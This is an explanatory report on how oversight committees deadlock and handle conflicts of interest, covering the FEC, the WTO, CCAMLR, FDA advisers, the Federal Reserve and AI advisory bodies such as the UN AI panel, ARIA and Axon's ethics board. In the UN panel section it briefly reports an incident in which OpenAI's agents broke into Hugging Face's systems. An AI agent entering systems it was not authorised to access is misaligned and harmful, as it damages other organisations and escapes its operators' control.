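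More recent deadlock rates depend heavily on what counts as deadlock. In *Supplemental Responses*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor gave Congress figures for 451 cases that commissioners had discussed in closed meetings and finished by the end of April 2023. In 64% of them, at least one vote ended with no position getting four votes. But commissioners sometimes propose a motion they expect to lose, then agree on something else. In only 14% of the cases, commissioners split on every vote except the one to close the file.

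Both figures leave out 168 easier cases that the commissioners settled without a meeting. Cooksey and two fellow Republican commissioners argued that this omission is one reason the figures overstate the divisions. Including the easier cases lowers the shares to 46.7% and 10.3%. The 10% to 14% range is probably the better measure of how often deadlock decides a whole case, though it doesn't account for how important those cases were.

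The Federal Election Commission split 2–2 in two prominent cases. One concerned a $130,000 payment to an actress who said she had had an affair with Donald Trump, and the other concerned whether Hillary Clinton's campaign had illegally coordinated with an outside group. Action required four votes and only four commissioners voted, so any one of them could block it. The Investigative Reporting Workshop concluded that ideology seemed to matter more than party loyalty, since Republican commissioners opposed action against candidates of both parties.

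### A second vote changes who benefits

Deadlock at the FEC does not always help the people who want less enforcement. Courts have treated a tied vote on whether to investigate as a dismissal, and have taken the official reasons from the commissioners who opposed the investigation. In a statement published by the FEC (2022), Weintraub objected that dismissing a case is a separate decision that needs its own majority. In her view, a case stays open if there is no majority to pursue it or to close it.

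Democratic commissioners used this gap to their advantage. Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, describes a plan, informally called Project Ripcord, that kept alive significant complaints that would otherwise have failed between 2018 and 2022. The commission needs four votes to investigate and four to defend itself in court, so three commissioners could withhold their votes to leave a complaint unresolved and the agency unable to defend its inaction. The apparent aim was to make federal courts step in, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Use FEC Deadlock to Their Advantage* (2021).

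Under the same voting rule, Republicans could block a proposal to investigate, and Democrats could block a proposal to close the file or defend the agency. Which side gained depended on what would happen if the proposal failed.

Democrats also preferred deadlock in some disputes over rules. After court decisions in 2010 loosened the limits on political spending, the commission took nearly five years to repeal regulations that those decisions had made obsolete. Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*, mainly blames commissioners who wanted stronger regulation and refused to approve the repeal without new disclosure requirements. Smith, a former FEC chairman, defends the commission's structure, so he isn't neutral either.

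### When too few members remain

A committee that needs a fixed number of votes can be paralysed even when its members agree. When the FEC has only three members in office, even a unanimous vote falls short of its threshold. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, counts four periods in which this has happened. The first lasted six months in 2008, the second lasted about nine months across 2019 and 2020, and the third, later in 2020, lasted about six months. The fourth began on 30 April 2025, after two resignations and President Trump's disputed removal of Commissioner Weintraub.

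Another resignation in October 2025 left two commissioners, both Democrats. Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by October the Senate had not held a hearing on either, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has not voted to resolve any enforcement cases since, and its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year.

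The commission was still without a quorum in December 2026, 19 months after losing it. There is a five-year limit on seeking civil penalties in court, and UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* cites an internal report that found 95 cases approaching it. If the delay continues, some people accused of breaking the law may escape a penalty even though no one voted in their favour.

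The commission can't respond to new problems either. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, asked it to help keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. Commissioner Shana Broussard told them the agency could not proceed.

### How one country emptied a court

The FEC can still act when two members dissent, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) decides by consensus, so any one of its 166 members can block a decision by objecting. This includes appointments to its Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in trade disputes.

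The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven seats with four-year terms, and it needed three members to hear an appeal. The United States blocked new appointments as terms ran out, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals.

WTO rules make it much easier to block an appointment than a ruling. A ruling takes effect unless every country, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States therefore had little chance of blocking individual rulings it disliked, but it could block the appointment of the people who made them.

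On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations beyond what members had agreed, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some of those complaints may be justified, but the consensus rule gives the other members no way to weigh them against the harm of having no appeals.

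With the court empty, the default outcome favours countries that lose disputes. A country that loses the first stage can stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear, which officials call an "appeal into the void". There have been 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many countries have chosen not to use this tactic, so the system still settles some disputes.

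Other members have partly worked around the veto with a temporary arrangement for hearing appeals among themselves. By March 2026, 61 members had joined and the arrangement had resolved two cases, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But it binds only the countries that join, and a country that benefits from blocked appeals has little reason to join.

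Deadlock at the WTO can also end a rule instead of preserving it. If an agreement has an expiry date, its opponents only need the deadlock to last until then. Since 1998, members had agreed not to charge customs duties on digital products such as software downloads. That agreement lapsed in March 2026 because they couldn't reach a consensus on what should follow it.

### Protecting the Antarctic by consensus

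The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the seas around Antarctica. It decides by consensus, so any of its 27 members can block a decision. The rule was originally meant to ensure that every country that might fish there accepted the same limits. Over time it became a veto for any member opposed to new protection (Vos Actualités, *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique*, 2026).

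In 2009 the Antarctic commission's members committed to creating a network of protected areas. By the end of their October 2026 meeting they had established only two, and five more proposals were waiting, according to a text from a coalition of conservation groups, published in The Ritz Herald as *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*. At that meeting China and Russia again blocked a plan by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, where fleets catch much of their krill. Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, and companies use them to make fish feed and omega-3 supplements.

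The veto has also restrained fishing. Norway proposed a higher krill limit in 2026 but couldn't get consensus, so the annual limit stayed at 620,000 tonnes (UA.News, *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, 2026). The consensus rule lets conservation-minded countries block an increase in the catch, even though it also prevents them from creating protected areas.

They lost that advantage in 2024, when CCAMLR let a measure expire that had spread the permitted krill catch across different areas. The next year, fleets reached the annual limit so quickly that the fishery closed early for the first time. Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025), using information from the conservation group WWF, attributes the early closure to the loss of the measure. Supporters needed every member's agreement to restore it, so a single opponent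 could block them.

Yet an expiry date may also have helped CCAMLR reach its largest agreement. In 2016 its members agreed to protect the Ross Sea region for 35 years, after which the protection ends unless they agree to continue it. Dziuda and Loeper's theory suggests why a time limit could make such a deal easier to reach. A country that might want to fish there later gives up less if the protection ends automatically than if ending it requires every other member's consent.

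The expiry date can explain at most part of the agreement, because members also negotiated over where fishing and research could continue. But how long protection lasts still matters to China, which has blocked other protected areas. In 2026 it proposed new limits on the size and duration of protected areas, and also submitted a plan for one of its own.

Supporters of the Ross Sea protected area will lose the advantage of the status quo when its 35-year time limit expires. Until then, any one of them can block early removal of the protection, but at the end of the 35 years a single opponent will be able to block its renewal.

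### The defence of deadlock

Defenders of high voting thresholds usually accept that such thresholds cause some deadlocks, but argue that a committee with a lower threshold could do something worse. If the FEC had seven members and needed four votes, for example, one party could investigate its opponents without support from the other.

Smith made this argument to Congress by comparing the FEC with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and split 3–2 along party lines on 26% of its major orders under one chairman. Smith argued that if the FEC used party-line votes that often to find that people had broken election law, there would be a crisis of democratic legitimacy. Even critics of the FEC have relied on its bipartisan rule. When Republicans complained that some investigations were partisan, the reform group Democracy 21 replied in a 2002 report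 that each investigation had needed at least one Republican vote.

Allen Dickerson, the Republican whose departure ended the FEC's quorum in 2025, said Congress had created "an agency that fails safe", as Campaigns & Elections' *FEC Commissioner Resigns, Paralyzing Campaign Watchdog* reports. This description is reasonable if the main danger is that a government will punish its political opponents, but less convincing if it is that candidates will break the law because nobody can stop them. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now campaigns for stronger enforcement, told CBS News that the long paralysis had led to more "boundary-pushing".

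Opinions about deadlock may also depend on who would control the majority. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* accuses Noti and another longtime FEC critic of suddenly discovering the virtues of bipartisan enforcement. If the accusation is fair, the two critics were somewhat inconsistent, but their shift also supports the defence of high thresholds, because people choosing a voting rule rarely know whether they will be in the majority when an important case arrives.

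On the seven-seat panel, a five-vote threshold would offer similar protection. If the developer, the investor and the rival all wanted shorter tests for the whole industry, they would need two more votes instead of one. But the threshold would also make it harder to lengthen a test that was already too short. The default rule determines whether a deadlock hurts the developer or the public, and a tie-break can prevent some deadlocks.

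The defence is also much weaker for unanimity than for a moderately high threshold. Under a five-vote rule, it takes three of the seven members to block a decision, so a member who wants to block one has to persuade two others. Under unanimity, the rival could block the release of a competitor's model for purely commercial reasons, even if the other six members had examined the evidence and found the model safe.

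## Do outside ties and career concerns change votes, and does openness help?

The rival developer on the seven-seat panel has an obvious reason to vote against a competitor's model. Other private interests are harder to spot. An academic may earn consulting fees from the company under review or want to look competent. Reformers usually propose openness as the remedy, which can mean making members declare their interests, publishing their votes or letting the public watch them debate.

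The best evidence on whether financial ties affect votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, asks committees of outside scientists for advice on some of them. Many of these scientists do paid work for drug companies. They must declare these ties before a meeting and they vote on the record, so researchers can compare their ties with their votes.

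### Ties are common but rarely decide the result

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict, and at 22%, more than half of the committee's members had one. Only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

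Lurie and colleagues could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug for 76 of these meetings. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict of interest never changed the result. It usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but that is weak evidence of bias. If 13 people all vote for a drug and four have conflicts, removing those four cuts the margin from 13 to nine even if money influenced nobody.

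Comparing members who sat in the same meeting is more informative. Those with a tie to the drug's maker or to a competitor were 1.1 times as likely to vote for the drug as colleagues without one. So if 60% of the members without ties support a drug, about 66% of those with ties do. On a committee of 13 with four members who have ties, the bias adds about a quarter of a vote on average, so it would change the outcome only when the vote was very close.

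The pattern behind that figure is odd because members with ties to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely to support the drug, whereas the rival on the seven-seat panel would do the opposite. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the whole industry. They had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the drug's own maker. Their estimate is compatible with such members being anywhere from 61% less likely to 39% more likely to support the drug, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the most obvious kind of conflict.

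But votes from paid consultants changed the outcome of a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study did not cover. At that meeting, 93% of the votes from people who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the other votes. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

### One client or several

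*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. That was enough to compare members with ties only to the drug's maker and members who also had ties to its competitors.

Members tied only to the maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. If 60% of members with no ties supported a drug, this would mean about 69% support among members tied only to its maker. For members who sat on the maker's advisory board and on no competitor's, the odds were nearly five times those of members with no ties, which would mean 88% support in the same example. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

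This makes sense if bias comes from having a stake in one firm beating the others. A scientist who advises five drug companies loses little when one of them fails. On the seven-seat panel, an academic who consults only for the developer would then be a bigger worry than one who consults for every AI company. But the second academic might still resist a rule that all those companies dislike, a bias that wouldn't show up in votes on single drugs.

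The data can't prove that the money changed anyone's mind either. Companies may choose advisers who already like their products and would have voted the same way without pay. The FDA had also screened members before they voted, so the records leave out people whose conflicts it judged too serious.

Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) summarises a study in which Cooper and Golec compared votes with objective criteria instead of with other members' votes. They found that committees with conflicted members did better when they recommended a drug, and they argue that strict rules keep highly qualified people out. Their result and Pham-Kanter's could both be true, since the people a company most wants to hire are often those who know most about the drug.

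FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to their conflicts of interest than to those of the scientists. Some of the representatives have ties to charities that drug companies help to fund. Lurie and colleagues had earlier noticed similar ties among people who addressed the committees from the floor. In 32 of the 44 patient-group testimonies that mentioned an organisation's conflicts, the speaker acknowledged money from a company with a stake in the hearing. The campaign group on the seven-seat panel therefore needs the same checks as the academics, since its donors could include the rival.

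How much any of this affects patients depends on the FDA, which doesn't have to follow its committees' advice. It did so in most cases between 2010 and 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side that favoured approval.

### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waivers

A committee that finds a conflict of interest can ask the member to declare it, stay out of the matter, or give up the interest, for example by selling shares. It can also grant a waiver, which lets the member take part despite the conflict.

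Recusal prevents a biased vote, but the committee also loses the member's expertise. No cardiologist took part in a 2005 FDA meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A recused member may also still influence the committee. Lurie and colleagues describe one who was recused for inventing a competing product, then gave a presentation in the public part of the same meeting.

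Divestment is the neatest solution for members who own shares, because it removes their stake and keeps their expertise on the committee. It doesn't help much with other interests. The law professor, who hopes for future consulting work, has nothing to sell, and the investor on the panel would no longer represent investors if it sold its stake.

The FDA has used waivers heavily. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that the agency could grant one if the interest was too small to affect the member's integrity, or if its need for the member outweighed the conflict. Interests above certain limits led to automatic exclusion. In the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, one such limit was an investment of $100,000 in an affected company.

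The value of a waiver depends on how much more accurate the insider is than an outsider, and how biased. Suppose two independent members each judge a model correctly 70% of the time. If an outsider who is right 60% of the time takes the third seat, the majority will be right 74% of the time. Now suppose the seat goes to an insider who reads the tests correctly 90% of the time, but ignores one bad result in five and votes for release anyway. The majority would then correctly stop an unsafe model 79% of the time and correctly release a safe one 88% of the time, so the waiver improves both decisions. But if the insider ignores half of the bad results, the majority stops an unsafe model only 68% of the time. An insider who ignores more than one bad result in three makes the committee worse at stopping unsafe models than the outsider would.

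In practice the committee has to guess that fraction for each person. It may also want to exclude people with sound judgement whose presence would make the public distrust the outcome. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) treats the appearance of a conflict separately from the conflicts that federal law regulates.

### When disclosure backfires

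Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and the one members object to least. It relies on the assumption that people who know about a bias will correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In one experiment, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more for an accurate guess suggested about $16 on average. Other advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did.

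The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than people who had not heard about the conflict. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, as the panel members in the earlier example did with their safety scores. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned.

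Later experiments narrowed the result. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it, because ignoring it felt like calling the adviser dishonest. This pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A committee can easily create both conditions. At FDA meetings, for example, an official reads out the members' conflicts so that they don't have to disclose them themselves.

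Sah and Loewenstein also found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that disclosure can improve advice when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Many turned down the payment that would have created the conflict so they would have nothing to disclose. This suggests telling candidates what the committee will publish before they accept a seat, while they can still drop a client who poses a conflict.

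The FDA's experience is less encouraging. In January 2002 it began requiring more detailed disclosure at meetings about particular drugs. Members soon gave nearly all the required details, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many members had conflicts or how many the FDA excluded. The rule didn't require the name of the competitor involved, and the share of conflicts for which the competitor was named fell from 54% to 1%.

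The coin-jar experiments only partly resemble a committee's work. Committee members have their own evidence and can question an adviser, while the guessers had only a glimpse of the jar and one suggestion. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't show that a committee would do better to keep conflicts secret.

### Experts who want to look competent

A committee member with no shares or clients still has a reputation to protect. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models experts who want both to make the right decision and to appear well informed, and who can share what they know before they vote.

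A small example shows why such experts like to appear united. Suppose two experts each test a model. Each is equally likely to be good, with tests that are always right, or poor, with tests no better than a coin toss, and outsiders can't tell which. If the tests agree, the chance that a given expert is good rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, at least one expert must be poor, and the chance for each falls to 33%. Both experts, including the one who was right, therefore look worse if the public sees that they disagreed.

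So they have a reason to argue in private and then defend the same conclusion in public. Visser and Swank found that reputation can also change the conclusion itself. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two experts should release it only if both tests indicate that it's safe. Outsiders who see a release infer that the tests agreed, so they put the chance that a given expert is good at 60%. If the experts hold the model back, the tests may have disagreed, so outsiders put that chance at 45%. Experts who care enough about looking good might therefore release the model even after a split result.

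This makes a unanimous report less informative than it seems, because the committee may have found overwhelming evidence or hidden a serious disagreement.

Publishing individual votes would remove some of this cover, but the effect depends on the voting rule, as Levy (2007) showed in *Decision Making in Committees*. Suppose the panel needs five votes out of seven to release a model early and publishes only the result. If the release goes ahead and ends badly, outsiders know that at least five members supported it, so they suspect every member of having done so. If the proposal fails, as few as three members may have opposed it, and outsiders can't tell which ones. An unsure member who worries about blame will therefore vote against early release.

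Levy found that secrecy generally pushes members towards whatever the voting rule favours. When votes are published, members can show confidence in their own judgement by backing the less expected option, so open committees adopt changes more often. But Levy also found that a secret vote can lead to better decisions than an open one if the voting rule is right.

The two models seem to make conflicting predictions about whether concern for reputation makes experts on secretive committees bold or cautious. The main reason is that Visser and Swank's experts confer before voting and can settle on a common position, while Levy's vote without conferring. Most real committees do some of both, so a designer can't determine from theory alone which effect will be larger.

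### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, went through something close to an experiment on openness. It used to record its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that transcripts going back to the 1970s existed. The committee then decided to publish them with a five-year delay.

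Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared how members responded to chairman Alan Greenspan's proposals before and after they learned that the public would eventually read their words. Afterward, members were less likely to voice disagreement in the meeting.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both benefits and costs of publishing meeting transcripts. They used software to sort the transcripts of Greenspan's meetings by subject, and compared newer members with experienced ones. Publication should affect newcomers most because their reputations are less established.

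After 1993, the newcomers came better prepared to the first part of each meeting, where members describe the state of the economy. They covered more subjects and cited more figures. In the second part, where members debate what to do, they participated less and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects. Hansen and colleagues measured how much a member's choice of subjects influenced what other members later talked about. By this measure, the newcomers' influence increased, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the loss of debate.

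Other things changed at the same time. In February 1994, for instance, the Federal Reserve began announcing its interest rate decisions straight after meetings. Comparing newcomers with veterans deals with part of this problem, because the announcements applied to everyone. The committee's members also broadly share a goal, unlike the seven on the panel. When a record is kept, a representative who must answer to an employer might become much more guarded than a central banker.

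### Publishing votes, reasons and minority reports

For an oversight committee, the case is strongest for publishing each member's vote and written reasons. Pham-Kanter needed a public record of votes to discover which ties go with biased votes. Publishing written reasons also rewards preparation, which improved at the Federal Reserve, and members can write their reasons after they finish arguing.

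Publishing votes has a drawback when members represent someone else. The developer's representative might privately accept that a model needs another month of testing but vote against the delay because colleagues at the company would see the vote. The European Central Bank has long kept individual votes confidential, partly to protect its members from national pressure. A secret ballot makes most sense when the pressure on members comes mainly from the people who appointed them. But on the seven-seat panel, it would also hide vote-selling.

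A minority report lets outvoted members publish their reasons alongside the decision. This makes it harder for a committee to pretend to be united, and it gives the next committee an argument to return to if the majority turns out to be wrong. It also helps experts who worry about looking foolish. In the example of the two testers, disagreement damages both their reputations because outsiders assume that somebody misread the evidence. But members can also disagree because of their values, as the campaign group did in the first section. If a minority report has to state the dissenters' estimate of the danger separately from the risk they will accept, readers can see which kind of disagreement it is.

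Some members will misuse the chance to publish dissents. The campaign group could write every dissent for its donors, and a member who plans to publish one may stop trying to persuade colleagues. Limiting the length of dissents and requiring that the majority see them before it votes would reduce both problems.

The case for broadcasting the discussion itself is much weaker. The Federal Reserve's members grew more guarded even though nobody would read their words for five years, and cameras would probably have a stronger effect. Members need to be able to ask basic questions and change their minds. Staff can still keep a full record for courts or a later inquiry, and the committee can publish the test data it used.

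Members may also copy each other during a meeting. In 2008 the FDA recommended that committee members all vote at the same time and then state their names, votes and reasons. This prevents a junior member from waiting to see how the chair votes, but keeps every vote public.

### Conflicts on the UN's scientific panel

Two disputes in September 2026 tested how AI bodies handle these problems. One involved the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence but have no power to regulate. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

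The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that its rules protect members' independence. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and their findings need no UN approval. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), which presents the panel as an example of good practice, reports that officials assessed declarations of interests before nominating the members and agreed on recusal or other steps where necessary.

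Critics say the panel has not done enough to show its independence. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates independence. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized its "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They also objected that the panel's first brief, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, treated the incident mainly as a technical failure when it should have examined OpenAI's conduct.

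There are simpler explanations for the brief than the donors' influence, since plenty of scientists with no such ties also study the technical side. The FDA research doesn't show whether the donors had any influence, because it measured members' own ties to drug companies, and a link to a company's donor is less direct. Someone who financed an AI company may also pay for research into AI's dangers, so the direction of any influence is unclear too.

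Some panel members have more direct ties. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said at a UN event in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Her employer would benefit if people worried less about AI. But the panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also called for a calmer debate that day, so the remark is poor evidence of bias.

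An FDA adviser with a conflict of interest can miss the meeting on one drug. Recusal is harder on the UN panel, which writes reports on the whole field of AI, because a member who works for an AI company has an interest in much of it. Publishing every member's declaration of interests, along with a note of who drafted which part, would therefore be especially useful. According to the UN's FAQ, members must disclose their interests, but the FAQ doesn't commit the UN to making them public.

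The resolution that created the panel also set out no process for adopting rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the equivalent UN-backed bodies on climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. These conflicts can involve ties to governments as well as companies. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

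Even careful checks by one institution can miss how a person's roles overlap. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the board has no say in individual grants. It didn't answer a question about declarations and recusals. Kahl complains that each institution examines its own decision and may assume somebody else has looked at the overlap. He makes no allegation against Bengio, and the grant went to the organisation.

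### A chairman with two jobs

The other dispute was about Matt Clifford, who chaired the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and took a job at Anthropic. ARIA funds ambitious research and doesn't regulate AI companies, but its chair can influence where public money goes and hears about promising work early. An AI company's employee in that role therefore has much the same conflict of interest as one who sits on an oversight committee.

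The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Parliament that officials learned of the new job on 31 July 2026. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from helping the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September.

Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to another minister, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign.

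Clifford said that he had finished his first full term and didn't want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan points out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the same facts fit both accounts. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Onwurah was not satisfied and said that "questions remain".

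McDonald defended the safeguards and said officials had kept them under review. He also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. His letter didn't identify any conflict that would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's alleges that ARIA did Anthropic any favours. The arrangement failed because it didn't persuade Parliament. Persuading MPs was probably harder because officials had known about the conflict for a month before the public did, and because MPs could judge the safeguards only after the decision. Publishing the terms with the appointment might not have saved the arrangement, but Clifford and the government would have had to defend them before he took the job.

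Recusal also suits a chair less well than an ordinary member, because a chair helps to set the agenda. At ARIA, so much of the work involves AI that it is hard to tell which matters affect Anthropic's interests. Under the government's terms for the handover, Clifford was to remain until 6 November but had to withdraw from discussions that could affect the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards. It also agreed to no partnerships with Anthropic in that period, so one man's conflict restricted what the whole agency could do.

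## How do advisory bodies on AI collapse?

ARIA survived its chair's resignation because an Act of Parliament created it. Many bodies that advise on AI have less protection because a company or government department sets them up, picks the members and can close them at will. Between 2015 and 2025, five American bodies broke up, lost one side of their membership, or finished having achieved little.

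### Google's council lasted nine days

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Five of the eight members were academics, including a privacy economist and a philosopher. The others were a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a company working on automation for energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

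The council was to consider some of the company's hardest ethical questions, such as how to handle facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary, but did not mention any power to stop a project.

Google's staff objected to James because of her positions on gay and transgender people. By 1 April almost a thousand employees, academics and others had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually called for her removal. TIME reported that one invitee also turned down a seat within the first week. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying that it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

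Google's council collapsed because of a dispute between the company and its employees, who had far more leverage than the council. The council's members had no time to fall out with each other, since their first meeting was due that same month. The year before, a staff revolt had forced Google to retreat from a military contract, and after the revolt the company wrote the AI principles that the council was meant to apply.

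Google could have dropped James and kept the other members. But Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, said Google had chosen her for "viewpoint diversity". A company can't easily remove someone for her views after inviting her for them. Google also hadn't explained how it chose members, so it had no published standard to use in defending her appointment. Google said only that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

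### Axon went around its ethics board

Axon's ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It advised on the civil rights problems of AI products for the police, and Axon had promised to consult it before major announcements. The arrangement worked fairly well for about four years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data.

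In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone. The members spent a year on the idea (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023, *Axon’s Project ION*). They limited their review to cases in which an officer might otherwise fire a gun, because a Taser reaches 25 feet at most. They then designed a trial with strict safeguards, such as a lock that only a supervisor could release, and voted on whether the trial should go ahead.

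In May 2022, the members voted eight to four against the drone. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and the four supporters thought the drone could prevent many of those deaths. The eight opponents took that benefit seriously but doubted that some 18,000 police agencies would respect the safeguards. Research on ordinary Tasers didn't settle the disagreement. One study in Chicago suggested that officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall, with no matching fall in their use of guns.

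The board had handled its disagreement well. But less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never evaluated that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" chief executive Rick Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

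Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. (A later Associated Press report implies eight, but the resignation statement lists nine names.) Since only eight members had opposed the trial, at least one of the nine must have voted for it. The members who left disagreed about the drone but agreed that Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

Axon halted its Taser drone project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*), and the board disbanded. By September the company had a new advisory council under one of its executive vice-presidents. The following year it bought a maker of military drones, and The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

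The board's earlier success didn't last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith called the trial early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, but he no longer had a board to request them through.

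### New York's task force had little to review

New York City created a task force in May 2018 to recommend how its agencies should use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions. Of the 20 people listed in its final report, nine were city officials, including all three chairs, and eleven came from universities, civil rights groups, the technology industry and elsewhere.

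The law that created it, Local Law 49, called for recommendations on six topics, including how residents could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could detect discrimination. But the law gave the members no power to demand information and didn't require the city to follow their advice.

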